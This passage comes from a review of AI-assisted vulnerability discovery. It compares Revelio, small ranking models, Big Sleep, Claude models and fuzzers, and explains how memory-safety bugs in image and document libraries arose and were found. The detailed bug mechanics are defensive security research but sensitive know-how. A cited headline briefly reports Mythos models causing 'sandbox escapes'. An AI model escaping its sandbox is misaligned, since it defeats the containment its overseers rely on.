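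Revelio must therefore have skipped many of Poppler's files or read them much less thoroughly. It may have left out files that no harness uses, and the line counts may include tests, data or code copied from other projects. The appendix lists limits on suspicions and attempts, but none on files. The team says it has not tested whether Revelio scales to very large codebases.

Revelio's recall on whole projects is probably lower than the 69% it scored on the benchmark, where it was told which file to search. Hou and colleagues argue that the benchmark measures recall fairly because Revelio would find a known bug in that file "if and only if a full scan would have found it". That holds only if a full scan reads the file just as carefully and then tests the same suspicion. In the ten-project tests, confirming a suspicion cost about $2, and the second stage of a whole-project scan cost $31 on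 average, enough for about 16 suspicions across all files. A real bug could rank among the top five suspicions in its own file but fall below the top 16 in a project with hundreds of files.

### Small models that only rank

Reading code takes less computation with a decision model, which writes no text. The model receives a fixed question, such as whether a function handles untrusted data, and returns a score for each permitted answer. It needs only one pass through the input, so it can run quickly on an ordinary graphics card. In *Look Here, Then Decide*, De Wachter, Volkov and colleagues (2026) used a small open model of this kind, Intern-Decision-4B, to search more than 4,000 C and C++ projects.

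Their system first chooses projects that many Linux distributions and other software collections include. Some later rounds concentrated on projects outside OSS-Fuzz. Two kinds of static analysis then select functions:

- One searches a project's history for incomplete fixes. If a developer had added the 10,000-pixel limit to the toy decoder but not to a similar decoder for another format, this analysis could list the second decoder.
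- The other searches the current code for dangerous patterns, such as a calculation that can overflow before a memory copy.

The decision model scores each selected function on whether it processes untrusted data and whether it contains the suspected type of mistake. These scores determine the order in which people and stronger agents review the functions. A bug counts as a finding only if it causes an AddressSanitizer report in a test program and then another failure in a build with extra protections.

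The search produced 187 confirmed findings, compared with Revelio's 19, but the standard of proof is different. De Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that outside data may be unable to reach some of the bugs. The same is true of SAILOR's crashes. They rated 160 of the 187 findings as high or critical severity, but they assumed the worst plausible effect of each bug. They name none of the affected projects because disclosure is still under way, so outsiders cannot yet check the findings or see how maintainers responded.

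### What the small model contributes

The decision model is poor at recognizing bugs by itself. AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen vulnerable function higher than a randomly chosen safe one, and guessing gives 0.5. The model's AUC was 0.73 when the safe functions were unrelated to the vulnerable ones, but only 0.56 when they were repaired versions of the vulnerable ones.

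A fixed bug in cJSON, a library for the JSON data format, shows why. A loop was supposed to check that each character of a number is a digit, but half of the check tested the first character every time. The fix changed one word, and the model's score fell only from 0.307 to 0.294.

To test the ranking, De Wachter and colleagues ran the search on old versions of 75 projects, each with one known vulnerability:

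| Stage | Vulnerabilities left |
|---|---|
| In the test | 75 |
| Selected by the static analysis | 29 |
| Scored by the model, after limits on each project's list | 18 |
| Among the project's 25 highest-ranked functions | 16 |

A random order would have put about 11 of the 18 in the top 25, so the model added about five to that number. The static analysis lost far more than that by never selecting 46 of the 75. It was weakest on use-after-free bugs, selecting two of eight.

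In the actual search, the model ranked 24 confirmed findings in the top ten of their lists, compared with about three in random order. De Wachter and colleagues call this 7.5-fold improvement an upper bound because reviewers started at the top of the model's ranking and so were less likely to confirm bugs further down.

Precision is hard to state as one number, and the paper gives no false-positive rate for the whole process. Its figures count functions that reviewers thought worth investigating, not confirmed bugs. These made up between 2.5% and 6.7% of random samples from the static analysis, and 24% to 42% of the functions near the top of the ranked lists. But the ranked lists had also passed other filters, and the list with the 42% share included a project that the team had used to develop the method. Without that project, its share was 17%.

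Small models may do better when the relevant code has already been found. *HoF-Bench* (2026) describes an earlier test in which small open models were given the isolated code for several bugs that frontier models had found, and recovered much of the published analysis. De Wachter and colleagues lost most of the known vulnerabilities at the step this test skipped, finding the relevant code.

### The cost of reading and the cost of proof

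The decision model processed 278 questions about OpenSSL in 63 seconds on a small desktop computer built for AI, which sold for about $4,000 to $7,000. A gaming PC with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card took under 30 seconds and gave nearly identical scores. The search used three of these desktops, and two of them could run the static analysis on about 1,000 projects an hour.

*Reva* (2026) presents another cheap screening method, which reads a larger model's internal state instead of asking the model for an answer. It scores 1,000 functions for about $1 on a rented graphics processor, while two agent-based detectors cost between $9 and $307 with the same models. At Reva's rate, scoring all 8,667 functions in GGML would cost about $10.

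De Wachter and colleagues did not record what the stronger agents and human reviewers cost, so their cost per finding can't be compared with Revelio's $16. They suggest that cheap searching lowers the total cost of finding a bug, but call this an untested hypothesis. Judging by Revelio's spending, the direct saving would probably be limited. Revelio spent about $215 of its $300 on confirming suspicions, so a free first stage would have saved only about $85. A cheap model could save more by ranking suspicions better, so that the expensive model wastes fewer attempts on false ones.

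## The bugs found in image and document libraries

Revelio scanned seven projects, and 14 of its 19 findings are in the four that handle images or documents. Google's Big Sleep and Anthropic's Claude models have found memory errors in similar libraries, often after years of fuzzing. A few causes account for most of these bugs, and taint tracking and slicing expose some kinds much more easily than others.

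### Why these libraries are prone to memory errors

Like the toy decoder, a real decoder uses numbers from the file to calculate how much memory to allocate. An image's header gives its width, height and number of color channels, and often the positions of other parts of the file. Older code often does the arithmetic on these numbers in 32 bits.

Many formats also describe the same data more than once. An HEIF image sequence, for example, groups its samples (individual frames) into chunks, and separate tables give the number of chunks, the number of samples, and extra information about each sample. These tables agree in an ordinary file, so a program that assumes they always agree can run for years without failing.

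Formats can also contain other formats. A PDF can hold fonts, drawing instructions and images in several encodings, so Poppler, a library that displays PDFs, needs code for all of them. FFmpeg's developers have an even larger task, since they say in a post reproduced by It's FOSS that the project "aims to play every video file ever made". Few people use or review the decoders for the rarest formats, but a file can still make FFmpeg run them.

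Compression adds another difficulty, because a program often has to reserve memory before the decompressed size is known. It must either rely on a size given in the file or calculate the worst case, and both can be wrong.

### Revelio's 19 findings by class

Hou and colleagues classify their findings across all seven projects as follows.

| Class | Found | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Integer overflow | 7 | 3 |
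| Heap buffer overflow | 7 | 4 |
| Out-of-bounds read | 3 | 2 |
| Integer underflow | 1 | 0 |
| Out-of-bounds write | 1 | 1 |

These classes overlap because some describe a bug's cause and others its effect. Judging by their titles, at least two of the bugs listed as heap overflows or out-of-bounds writes start with an integer that wraps around, so faulty arithmetic is behind at least 10 of the 19 bugs, including the 8 in the integer classes. A "heap buffer overflow" can be a read or a write, and some of those listed are reads, so bugs other than the single "out-of-bounds write" may also corrupt memory.

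One of the ten fixed bugs is in the network program dnsmasq. The other nine are in image and document libraries:

| Library | What goes wrong | Severity, according to the team |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEXR | a shift by too many bits | critical |
| OpenEXR | a missing length check | critical |
| libheif | a wrong chunk count in a track | moderate |
| libheif | a component number that wraps | moderate |
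| libheif | sample and chunk counts that disagree | high |
| libheif | a tile count that wraps | moderate |
| libheif | an unchecked array size in a track | moderate |
| Poppler | an overflow when multiplying an image's width | moderate |
| Poppler | a shift by too many bits | moderate |

A shift moves the bits of a number left or right. Shifting a 32-bit number by 32 bits or more is undefined behavior in C, and UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer reports it. Such a report proves that a calculation went wrong, but the error leads to an invalid memory access only if the program uses the result in certain ways. Revelio's count of 19 "memory-safety vulnerabilities" is therefore broader than a count of invalid memory accesses.

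The mix of bugs depends on the tool and its targets. Anthropic's (2026) public list of CVEs for bugs that its Claude models found has 12 entries for the office suite LibreOffice. Ten are out-of-bounds writes, and all 12 are rated medium.

### OpenEXR: a length that the code did not check

OpenEXR is a library for EXR, a high-quality image format that the film industry uses. An EXR image can include a manifest, a table that names the objects in a scene. Because many names start the same way, the library saves space by storing only what differs from the previous name. For instance, if `castle/tower/window` comes after `castle/tower/door`, its entry contains only the number of characters the two names share at the start, 13, and then `window`.

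Each entry starts with a one-byte number, or a two-byte number if the previous name is longer than 255, the largest value one byte can hold. OpenEXR used the previous name's length to decide whether to read one byte or two from the current entry. *CVE-2026-42216*, a record in the US government's vulnerability database (NVD), explains that the code never checked that the current entry had two bytes, so the program read past the end of an entry that was too short. The branch for one-byte numbers also lacked a length check.

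Hou and colleagues report that this bug was present for ten years. Released versions probably contained it for about five, since the earliest affected version NVD lists is 3.0.0 and the 3.0 series dates from 2021. Hou and colleagues may be counting from when the code was first written.

The missing check is easy to see when reading these few lines. OSS-Fuzz had been fuzzing OpenEXR for six years, but to trigger the bug, a fuzzer must produce a file that meets three conditions at once. The file must pass the checks on the way to the manifest, pass the manifest's own checks on structure and ranges, and contain two neighboring entries whose lengths have the wrong relationship. Coverage feedback helps with the first two conditions, since each check passed leads to new code. It helps little with the third, because the same line runs whether or not the entry is long enough. This explanation comes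 from reading the code, not from measuring how far OSS-Fuzz's inputs got.

Static analysis has a different problem with this bug. A simple pattern can match any string access with no length check before it, but a large library has very many of those, and most are safe. Hou and colleagues argue that such a bug survives because sorting the matches takes so much work.

Ordinary taint tracking might not have reported this bug either. A typical rule looks for a position in memory that untrusted data controls, but here the positions are always the first and second bytes, and the file controls the length of the entry. An analyzer would need a rule that treats a fixed position as dangerous when the length is untrusted, and that rule would produce many more warnings.

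A backward slice from the read would be more useful. It would include the code that splits the manifest into entries and the condition on the previous name, which is enough to see that nothing checks the current entry's length. But someone would first have to choose this read from all the similar ones as the slicing criterion. Revelio's cheap model selected it by reading the file.

### Sizes that overflow before an allocation

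Several of the fixed bugs closely resemble the toy decoder. In libheif, a function took the width and height of a mask (a map of which pixels to use) from the file and multiplied them as 32-bit numbers. Mondoo's *CVE-2026-47714* describes how the product could wrap before the program divided it by eight to get a number of bytes. When it wrapped, the program allocated too little memory. Version 1.22.0 fixed this. The record doesn't include the finder's name, so a language model may not have found the bug, but it shows that the toy example is realistic.

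Poppler had a similar bug in `tilingPatternFill`, a function that fills an area with a repeated picture. According to Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-10118* (2026), an integer overflow there led to an undersized allocation and then an out-of-bounds write. AISLE, a company that uses AI to look for vulnerabilities, credits itself with the discovery in its own *CVE-2026-10118*. Ubuntu gives the bug a severity score of 7.8 out of 10, which counts as high, and has released fixed packages.

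Big Sleep found another overflow in ImageMagick, a widely used collection of image tools. The bug is in the handling of MNG, an animated relative of PNG whose files can specify that an image be enlarged. NVD's *CVE-2025-55154 Detail* (2025) says that the calculations of the enlarged size could overflow and corrupt memory. ImageMagick fixed the bug in versions 6.9.13-27 and 7.1.2-1.

Big Sleep also found a second bug in the same function. When the function enlarged an image whose transparency was stored separately from its colors, it could read past the end of a heap block. NVD's *CVE-2025-55004 Detail* (2025) says this could probably leak whatever was next in memory into the output image. On a website that converts pictures for users, that might expose another user's data.

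Taint tracking is well suited to finding overflows like this one and the one in the toy decoder. It would also flag many safe calculations, because nearly every image decoder multiplies a width by a height. A slice can show whether the program limits these values before multiplying them. Knowledge of the format helps little, because the error is in ordinary arithmetic.

An analyzer using this method would find the two shift bugs only if someone added the number of bits to shift by as a sink, because lists of sinks usually consist of functions that allocate or copy memory.

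### Two numbers that should agree

In other bugs, every calculation is correct, but the program uses one number to allocate memory and a different one to access it. One of Revelio's findings in libheif is an example. A HEIF sequence can contain a table of extra information about its samples, with its own sample count. NVD's *CVE-2026-41071 Detail* explains that libheif went through that many samples while moving along its list of chunks, but didn't check that the chunks covered them all. If the count was too high, it went past the end of the list. The error occurs while the library opens the file, without any further action by the user.

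libheif made nearly the same mistake in the code that works out when to show each frame. There, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-47254* (2026), the number of chunks could be too small for the number of samples in another table. Version 1.22.0 fixed both bugs.

Claude found a size mismatch in Poppler that did not require inconsistent tables. When a PDF fills an area with a repeated tile, Poppler allocates memory for the tile. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-0BETG8WD · poppler* describes how a mask used in the tile took its size from the whole page rather than from the tile. A later function used the mask's dimensions to copy it into the tile's memory, so it wrote past the end whenever the page was larger than the tile. Pages normally are larger, but only an unusual combination of PDF features ran this code.

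FFmpeg's decoder for EXR images had several bugs of this kind. FFmpeg has its own implementation of the format, separate from OpenEXR, so a fix in one does nothing for the other. Big Sleep found at least four errors in how it handles DWA, one of the format's compression methods:

- The decoder always used three color channels without checking that the image had three, as recorded in remotebranch.eu's *Commit graph*, a copy of FFmpeg's change log.
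- It accessed data outside the image's width and height, according to an August 2025 entry in the log at remotebranch.eu.
- It went out of bounds on images with odd dimensions, according to a later entry at remotebranch.eu.
- It read past the end of an array of decompressed data, which FFmpeg (2025) fixed by adding checks on that data.

For bugs like these, taint tracking leads to the right area but does not identify the error. It would report that the file influences both the allocation and the loop, even if both used the same number. The three-channel bug is harder to find because the number three is a constant in the program, and the code never reads the value it should be compared with.

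A slice can show the allocation and the loop together. In the libheif bugs, the relevant statements are fairly close together, so even a short slice would include them. In Poppler, one function allocates the tile, a second creates the mask and a third copies it, and they share data through the renderer's state. A slicer that fails to track a pointer between these functions would leave out the allocation, without which the loop looks harmless.

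Knowing the file format helps more in finding missing checks between related counts than in finding overflows. A reader who knows that two tables in a HEIF file describe the same samples will look for the code that compares their counts. Otherwise, the counts look like unrelated variables, with no obvious reason to compare them.

### Buffers that are slightly too small

CGIF, a library that writes GIF images, had a bug that depended on how GIF compression works. Carlini, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic described it in February 2026 as one of three examples of bugs that Claude Opus 4.6 had found.

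GIF compresses images with a method called LZW, which builds a dictionary as it goes. At first the dictionary has one code for each color. The encoder adds a code for each new sequence of pixels it meets, and can output that code when the sequence occurs again. The dictionary holds at most 4,096 codes. When it is full, the encoder outputs a "clear" code and starts a new dictionary.

For an image with *n* pixels, CGIF allocated room for

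1 + *n* + 1

codes: a clear code at the start, one code for each pixel and an end code. This allows for an image that LZW cannot shorten at all. However, if the encoder resets the dictionary *r* times, it can need room for

1 + *n* + *r* + 1

codes. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-G1XC2M5V · cgif* (2026) identifies this missing *r* as the cause. Most images compress well enough to leave plenty of spare room, but on an image with little repetition the encoder could write past the end of the buffer. The February report says that CGIF assumed compressed data would always be smaller than the original. The formula shows a more careful programmer, who had allowed for the worst case and forgotten one part of it.

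Carlini and colleagues point out that testing every line and branch of the code would not necessarily reveal the bug. An ordinary image can fill the dictionary and run the reset code without causing an overflow. The overflow happens only when the image also compresses so badly that the spare room runs out. Symbolic execution would also have difficulty finding the bug, because it would have to follow thousands of steps before the dictionary filled for the first time.

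Taint tracking would connect the number of pixels to the allocation and the pixels to the output, but it would find the same connections in any image encoder. A slice from the write would help by bringing the formula and the encoding loop together. A reader would still have to work out how many codes the loop can output in the worst case, so finding this bug depends more on understanding the format than finding any other bug described here.

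Anthropic's two accounts of the CGIF bug conflict in other ways. The February report credits Opus 4.6 and describes an input that proved the vulnerability was real. The later record credits Claude Mythos Preview and says nobody had yet reproduced the bug by running the program. The maintainer's patch is firmer evidence than either account that the buffer was too small.

Big Sleep found a simpler case in FFmpeg's code for DASH, a streaming format whose playlists contain web addresses. FFmpeg sometimes added a slash to the end of an address without reserving a byte for it. FFmpeg's *New commits on branch release/5.1* describes the result as a write one byte past the end of an array. A slice containing the allocation and the code that adds the slash would be enough to find the bug without knowing anything about DASH.

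### Fixes that stopped short

Opus 4.6 found a bug in Ghostscript, a program that processes PostScript and PDF files, by reading the project's history. The model had first tried fuzzing and then reading the code, but neither produced anything significant. It then found an old change relevant to security. According to Cyber Security News, that change concerned bounds checks on a stack during font handling.

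One call to the function had needed a check, so the model searched for other calls that might need one too. It found one without the check and confirmed the bug with a file that crashed Ghostscript.

An earlier fix is a valuable clue because it shows that the developers considered the mistake real. It also narrows the search from the whole program to the places that call one function. Taint tracking and slicing could help judge each of these places, but neither would identify them as the place to start. KNighter and the history search by De Wachter and colleagues use the same kind of clue more systematically.

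Fixes are incomplete often enough to make rechecking them worthwhile. The libheif 1.22.0 release notes include an advisory for an integer overflow that bypassed the fix for an earlier CVE. The first gpsd fix was also incomplete.

### Why years of fuzzing did not find them

Revelio found its 19 bugs using only the projects' own harnesses, so fuzzers had not missed them for lack of a harness. The fuzzers had not generated the inputs that trigger the bugs, or perhaps in some cases they had, but the sanitizer did not report an error. AddressSanitizer does not report a calculation that wraps around unless an invalid memory access follows.

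Triggering most of the bugs requires a file that is almost valid. Random changes tend to break a file's structure, so the decoder rejects it early. Compressed data makes this worse, because changing one byte can alter all the decompressed output that follows. A language model can read the decoder's checks and write a file that passes them but violates the condition the code fails to check.

Fuzzers also run some parts of a program much less often than others. Carlini and colleagues' third example is a bug in the smart-card tool OpenSC. They looked at statistics on which code existing fuzzers had run and found that the fuzzers had seldom reached the faulty line, because many conditions had to hold first.

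Harnesses do matter for other bugs. In version 1.22.0, libheif's developers overhauled their OSS-Fuzz setup and added fuzzers for image tiles, the general functions that programs call, and the encoders, evidently because they thought the old fuzzers left too much of the library untested.

### Bugs that Revelio missed

Later records from libheif and Poppler give some idea of Revelio's recall on whole projects, which its own tests could not measure. Revelio found five bugs in libheif 1.21.2. The next version, 1.22.0, fixed problems covered by 18 security advisories. Even if each of Revelio's five bugs has its own advisory, the other 13 cover different bugs. A few of those, such as an infinite loop and a null pointer, are types Revelio does not count, and others may be in optional code that no harness includes. But most are out-of-bounds accesses, overflows or uses of uninitialized memory, which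 Revelio is meant to find.

The tile bug in Poppler is a clearer example. Anthropic recorded it in March 2026, and a patch came out in May. Revelio scanned version 26.04.0, from April, and reported two other bugs but not this one. The tile bug must have been in that version, and Anthropic's crash report comes from a fuzzing harness, so Revelio could in principle have confirmed it. The overflow that AISLE found in `tilingPatternFill` was probably in that version too.

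This suggests that one scan misses many bugs. Revelio's findings are no less useful for that, and a maintainer could afford to run it several times.

### How severe the bugs are

Severity ratings for the same bug often differ, as these examples show:

| Bug | Ratings |
|---|---|
| OpenEXR's missing length check | critical (9.1), high (8.1), medium |
| libheif's extra sample count | high, medium (5.1) |
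| Poppler's tile and page mismatch | high, high |
| A fixed-size buffer in GraphicsMagick | critical, high |

The OpenEXR scores come from OSV's *UBUNTU-CVE-2026-42216* (2026), a record in a public vulnerability database. The 9.1 and the 8.1 differ only on whether a person has to do something, such as open the file, before the bug takes effect. That depends on the program using OpenEXR. A person has to open the file in an image viewer, but a server that processes uploads might open it automatically. The medium rating is Ubuntu's own priority for fixing the bug.

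For libheif, Hou and colleagues chose a severity rating of high, while GitHub's advisory gives a score of 5.1 under a newer version of the scoring system. The last two rows compare Claude's rating with that of the security firm that checked it. *ANT-2026-5BD488PV · graphicsmagick/graphicsmagick* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a program that copied a name from a configuration file into a fixed-size buffer. The firm rated this bug one level lower than Claude did.

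There is less evidence that the Ghostscript bug could cause serious harm. Anthropic's example file crashes the program, and Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) also lists a crash as the consequence. Anthropic still counted the bug among more than 500 "high-severity" vulnerabilities.

### How maintainers responded

Some maintainers acted quickly. CGIF's maintainers released a patch on January 19, 2026, the day Anthropic sent the report. OpenEXR's developers confirmed that a length check was missing and fixed the bug in all three release series they maintain.

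Ghostscript's fix took longer to be released. Two weeks after Anthropic's announcement, Joe Malcolm wrote to a security mailing list that the fix was in Ghostscript's source code but not yet in any release (Malcolm, 2026, *OpenSC, ghostscript, cgif issues from the recent Anthropic disclosure*). None of the three bugs in the announcement appeared to have a CVE entry. Malcolm wondered whether the maintainers disagreed with Anthropic about the bugs' importance, and whether the other 500 or so bugs also lacked entries.

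Released fixes take time to reach the many people who get these libraries from a Linux distribution. Debian's *CVE-2026-42216* still listed every Debian version of OpenEXR as vulnerable after the OpenEXR project had released its fix. Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-55004* (2025) still marked the ImageMagick package in Ubuntu 25.10 as vulnerable three months after ImageMagick's fix for the transparency bug, though the 24.04 package was not affected.

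FFmpeg's developers fixed the bugs Big Sleep reported, but they also criticized the reports. In autumn 2025, after Big Sleep reported a bug in the decoder for a 1995 video game, they called the finding "CVE slop". According to It's FOSS, they asked whether companies worth trillions of dollars should search volunteers' code for security problems without supplying fixes.

Such reports create work for developers, some of which is recorded in the change log. The developer who fixed the EXR decoder's handling of odd dimensions had no real file of that kind, so could not tell whether the new code would decode one correctly. FFmpeg now asks users who have one to send it in. The fix for the missing byte in the DASH code came with a comment inviting a "prettier solution".

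Maintainers have not kept up with the reports. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 suspected vulnerabilities of all kinds to 680 projects. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of them and patched 629, about 12% of all those reported. Security firms had confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but Anthropic sent 3,225 reports without that review, some of them because maintainers asked for unchecked findings.

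Delays also meant that some of Anthropic's reports came too late to help fix real bugs its model had found. The patch for Poppler's tile bug came out six days before Anthropic's report reached the maintainers, and the one for GraphicsMagick came out a day before. The security company VulnCheck counted 18 published findings that projects had patched before Anthropic reported them.

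## Agents that work without a static analyzer, and fuzzers

Claude Opus 4.6 found the bugs in Ghostscript and CGIF using the source code, ordinary command-line tools and a way to run the programs, with no taint paths or slices to start from. Such results support giving a strong model a shell, a debugger and a sanitizer and letting it decide what to read, as an alternative to most of the designs described so far. If the model can trace a value from a file header to a memory copy by itself, a taint engine may add little but would still need maintenance.

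### Big Sleep and the SQLite bug

Google's Big Sleep already worked roughly this way in 2024. Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, developed the agent with Google DeepMind. Its tools included a source code browser and a debugger that could run the program and pause it at a chosen line. That autumn, the agent found a memory error in SQLite, a widely used database engine. SQLite's developers fixed the bug the day they received the report, before the affected code reached an official release. Project Zero believed this was the first public example of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory-safety bug in widely used software.

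The team collected recent changes to SQLite's code, removed the trivial ones by hand, and gave the agent a change together with the developer's description of it. The agent then looked for related problems that the change had left unfixed. The team thought that current models would do better with this starting point than with an open-ended search. Other systems start from a taint path or an analyzer's warning.

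The faulty function uses a column number to calculate a position in a small array. It did not handle a special column that SQLite numbers −1, so it could write before the start of the array. The agent, which ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, began with a vague suspicion about nearby code. Its first test failed because the build lacked an extension. A later test made the program stop at an assertion that SQLite's developers had written, and the agent explained the cause clearly only after that.

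Release builds of SQLite omit this assertion, so in those builds the bug could silently corrupt memory. The agent benefited from a check people had already put in the code, much as Code-Augur later benefited from assertions it wrote itself. Project Zero describes one successful run and does not report how many failed.

Fuzzers had missed the bug mainly because of their setup. OSS-Fuzz's harness left out the extension that contains the function, and another harness had an older version without the bug. The team then fuzzed a suitable build for 150 CPU-hours with AFL, the predecessor of AFL++, and did not find it. AFL works poorly on database queries because SQLite rejects most randomly altered ones as invalid. The team thought a fuzzer designed for the target would probably be at least as effective as Big Sleep.

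### Claude Opus 4.6 with ordinary tools

By February 2026, Carlini and colleagues had used Opus 4.6 to find more than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities, all of which they say they validated. They put the model in a virtual machine with current open-source projects, standard utilities, debuggers and fuzzers. They gave it no special instructions for using these tools and no custom harness that supplied knowledge about finding bugs.

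The team concentrated on memory corruption because crashes and sanitizers make it fairly easy to check. The model reviewed the crashes, removed duplicates and ranked the rest. People then validated each bug. This process includes the confirmation step that SAILOR and Revelio use and omits only the separate static analysis.

The model could still improvise some static analysis. After fuzzing and reading the code failed in OpenSC, it searched for calls to functions that programmers often misuse. It found several consecutive calls to `strcat`, which appends one string to another without checking that there is room. Flawfinder searches for the same kind of call, but it cannot determine from the surrounding code whether the buffer is large enough.

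It is hard to tell from the total of 500 whether static analysis would have helped, because Carlini and colleagues do not report what the same model would have found with an analyzer. They also do not report how many projects they searched or how much the search cost.

*Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that started with Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs untrusted code from websites and can be studied separately from the rest of the browser. After 20 minutes, Opus 4.6 reported a use-after-free in the engine. By the time people had validated and submitted it, the model had produced 50 more distinct inputs that caused crashes.

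In two weeks, the model found 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of which Mozilla rated high severity. Those 14 are equal to almost a fifth of the number of high-severity Firefox vulnerabilities that Mozilla fixed in all of 2025. The team scanned nearly 6,000 C++ files and submitted 112 reports, so about one report in five described a vulnerability. The others may still have described real bugs, because Mozilla had asked for all crashes, including those with no clear effect on security.

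Ben Asher and colleagues attribute part of the success to "task verifiers", trusted tools that let the agent check its work as it goes. They found that Claude works best with such a tool. The Firefox result therefore supports using a strong model with good feedback, but it is not evidence that a model can work without any tools.

### Results from the Mythos models

Anthropic's Mythos models are stronger still. Lbath and colleagues cite an April 2026 report in which Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of vulnerabilities rated high or critical and had needed human help in very few cases. Anthropic limited access to selected partners. Kovacs (2026) writes in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that the company released Mythos 5.2 in November and reported that it was even better at finding vulnerabilities.

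The newest totals cover Anthropic's whole program and all kinds of vulnerabilities. By November 2, 2026, its models had found 37,966 possible vulnerabilities, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). Outside reviewers had confirmed 6,009 of the 6,376 they examined, or 94.2%.

That is a very high rate, and the 372 accurate reports that pancake received for radare2 are consistent with it. But reviewers had examined only 17% of the candidates. If they received the most convincing ones first, the rest would be less reliable. The totals also don't show how many bugs the models missed in the same code.

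### Big Sleep against a specialized fuzzer

Two years after the SQLite find, Project Zero compared Big Sleep with Fuzzilli, a fuzzer that generates programs to test JavaScript engines (Groß 2026, *Fuzzers vs. AI*). Big Sleep's developers had expected this kind of specialized fuzzer to do at least as well as their agent. Google runs both on V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, where both look for bugs in newly added code. Fuzzilli runs continuously, while Big Sleep reviews new changes once a day and writes a test case for each bug it finds.

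The comparison covers April to September 2026, and the winner depends on what one counts:

| | Big Sleep | Fuzzilli |
|---|---|---|
| All bug reports | 441 | 316 |
| Reports classed as vulnerabilities | 95 | 178 |
| Vulnerabilities that were not duplicates and led to a fix | 45 | 37 |

Big Sleep's total includes many configuration problems with little effect on security. Fuzzilli's reports include many duplicates, because the system that files them can report the same bug twice if two crashes have slightly different call histories. The last row is the fairest measure. Groß calls the result roughly a tie, and with counts this small, a difference of eight could easily be due to chance.

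The bug tracker shows a 25% overlap between the vulnerabilities that the two systems reported. Groß thinks this figure is likely too low, probably in part because developers may fix a bug that one system reports before the other can find it. In separate experiments with vulnerabilities reported since 2023, the estimated overlap was about 60%. Even at that level, someone using only one of the two approaches would miss a large share of the bugs, so Groß recommends using both.

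Groß does not compare the cost per bug. Engineers have worked on the fuzzing system's efficiency but not yet on Big Sleep's.

V8 is a hard test for an agent because it already has a mature fuzzer built for JavaScript engines. A small C library with one general-purpose harness would probably have more bugs left for the agent to find. The comparison concerns new code, so it does not show which method is better at finding old bugs, and it does not include a static analyzer.

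### Logic bugs, where the simplest methods won

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (December 2026) reports that the simplest of four methods for finding logic bugs worked best. This seems to favor plain reading of code, but in a logic bug, a program breaks a rule about how it should behave, often without crashing or accessing invalid memory. For example, AddressSanitizer would report nothing if a database returned the wrong rows.

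*Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the test set of 21 known bugs: nine in SQLite, eight in the image library image-png, and four in the compression libraries zstd (three) and Brotli (one). The model received the faulty code without the patch. It succeeded if it submitted an input that produced different results in the faulty and patched versions. Each method used Claude Mythos 5 and had three runs per bug.

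In the informed trials, the researchers told the model which rule the code should follow, while in the blind trials it had to work out the rule itself.

| Method | Blind | Informed |
|---|---|---|
| An agent reviews the code | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| The model tries to write an informal proof that the code is correct | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing with the model's help | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution that the model directs | 0 | 13, of which the engine confirmed 2 |

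The 13 successes in the last row came from the model reading the source code during the trial, so symbolic execution itself contributed little.

These results do not carry over directly to memory errors. Fuzzing and symbolic execution work best when a tool can recognize errors automatically, and a sanitizer does this for memory errors but not for logic bugs. The blind trials therefore removed one of the main strengths of both methods. This does not fully explain the results, because fuzzing found only one bug even when the model knew the rule.

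The improvement in the informed trials may be more relevant to memory safety. Identifying the rule was evidently a large part of the difficulty, whereas for a memory error the basic rule is known from the start: the program must stay within the blocks it has allocated and not yet freed. None of the four methods used taint tracking or slicing, so the study cannot show whether these would have helped.

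The choice of model made at least as much difference as the choice of method. In blind code review, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Opus 4.5 found five and Mythos 5.2 found 15. A system with an analyzer and an older model could easily find fewer bugs than a newer model working alone, even if the analyzer helped.

### The same model with and without static analysis

Measuring what a static analyzer contributes requires running the same model with and without it, and few published comparisons do this. SAILOR's does, and CodeQL helped greatly, though part of the gain may come from running time. None of Revelio's tests removed only the static hints, and the totals for Opus 4.6 and Mythos have no such control.

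In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) tested four models with different amounts of help. All used DeepSec, an open-source scanner that uses simple patterns to select files and has an agent investigate them. The target was a web service of about 150 TypeScript files, and its vulnerabilities were not public at the time. Ordinary TypeScript code does not have C's memory errors.

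In the first setup, the agent received a minimal prompt to look for security vulnerabilities. The second used a more detailed prompt that described types of vulnerability and common causes of false alarms. The third added information from CodeQL to the detailed prompt: which functions call which, where outside data enters, and which operations are risky. Between the first setup and the third, the number of confirmed findings, weighted by severity, rose 86% for Gemma-4-31B (the weakest model), 36% for GLM-5.1, 20% for Composer-2.5 and 2% for GPT-5.5 (the strongest).

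This comparison changes the prompt and the CodeQL information together. The unweighted counts, which are averages of two runs, separate them:

| Model | Minimal prompt | Detailed prompt | Detailed prompt and CodeQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.0 | 21.0 | 25.5 |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.5 | 71.5 | 42.0 |
| Composer-2.5 | 72.5 | 91.5 | 87.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.0 | 86.5 | 80.0 |

Once the models had the detailed prompt, adding the CodeQL information helped only Gemma. It appeared to hurt GLM-5.1 badly, but the two sets of GLM runs may have differed in some other way. A GLM run cost $71 with the detailed prompt alone and $24 with CodeQL added, even though CodeQL gave the model more to read, so GLM must have done much more work in the runs without CodeQL.

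How the models received the information also mattered. In another setup, they got a short summary and a tool for querying the call graph, much like an agent that uses codebadger. Gemma used the tool in about a tenth of its tasks. GPT-5.5 used it in all of them, but averaged 77.5 findings, compared with 91 when it received a similar call graph as text at the start. Giving an agent a query tool therefore doesn't guarantee better results, even if the agent uses it.

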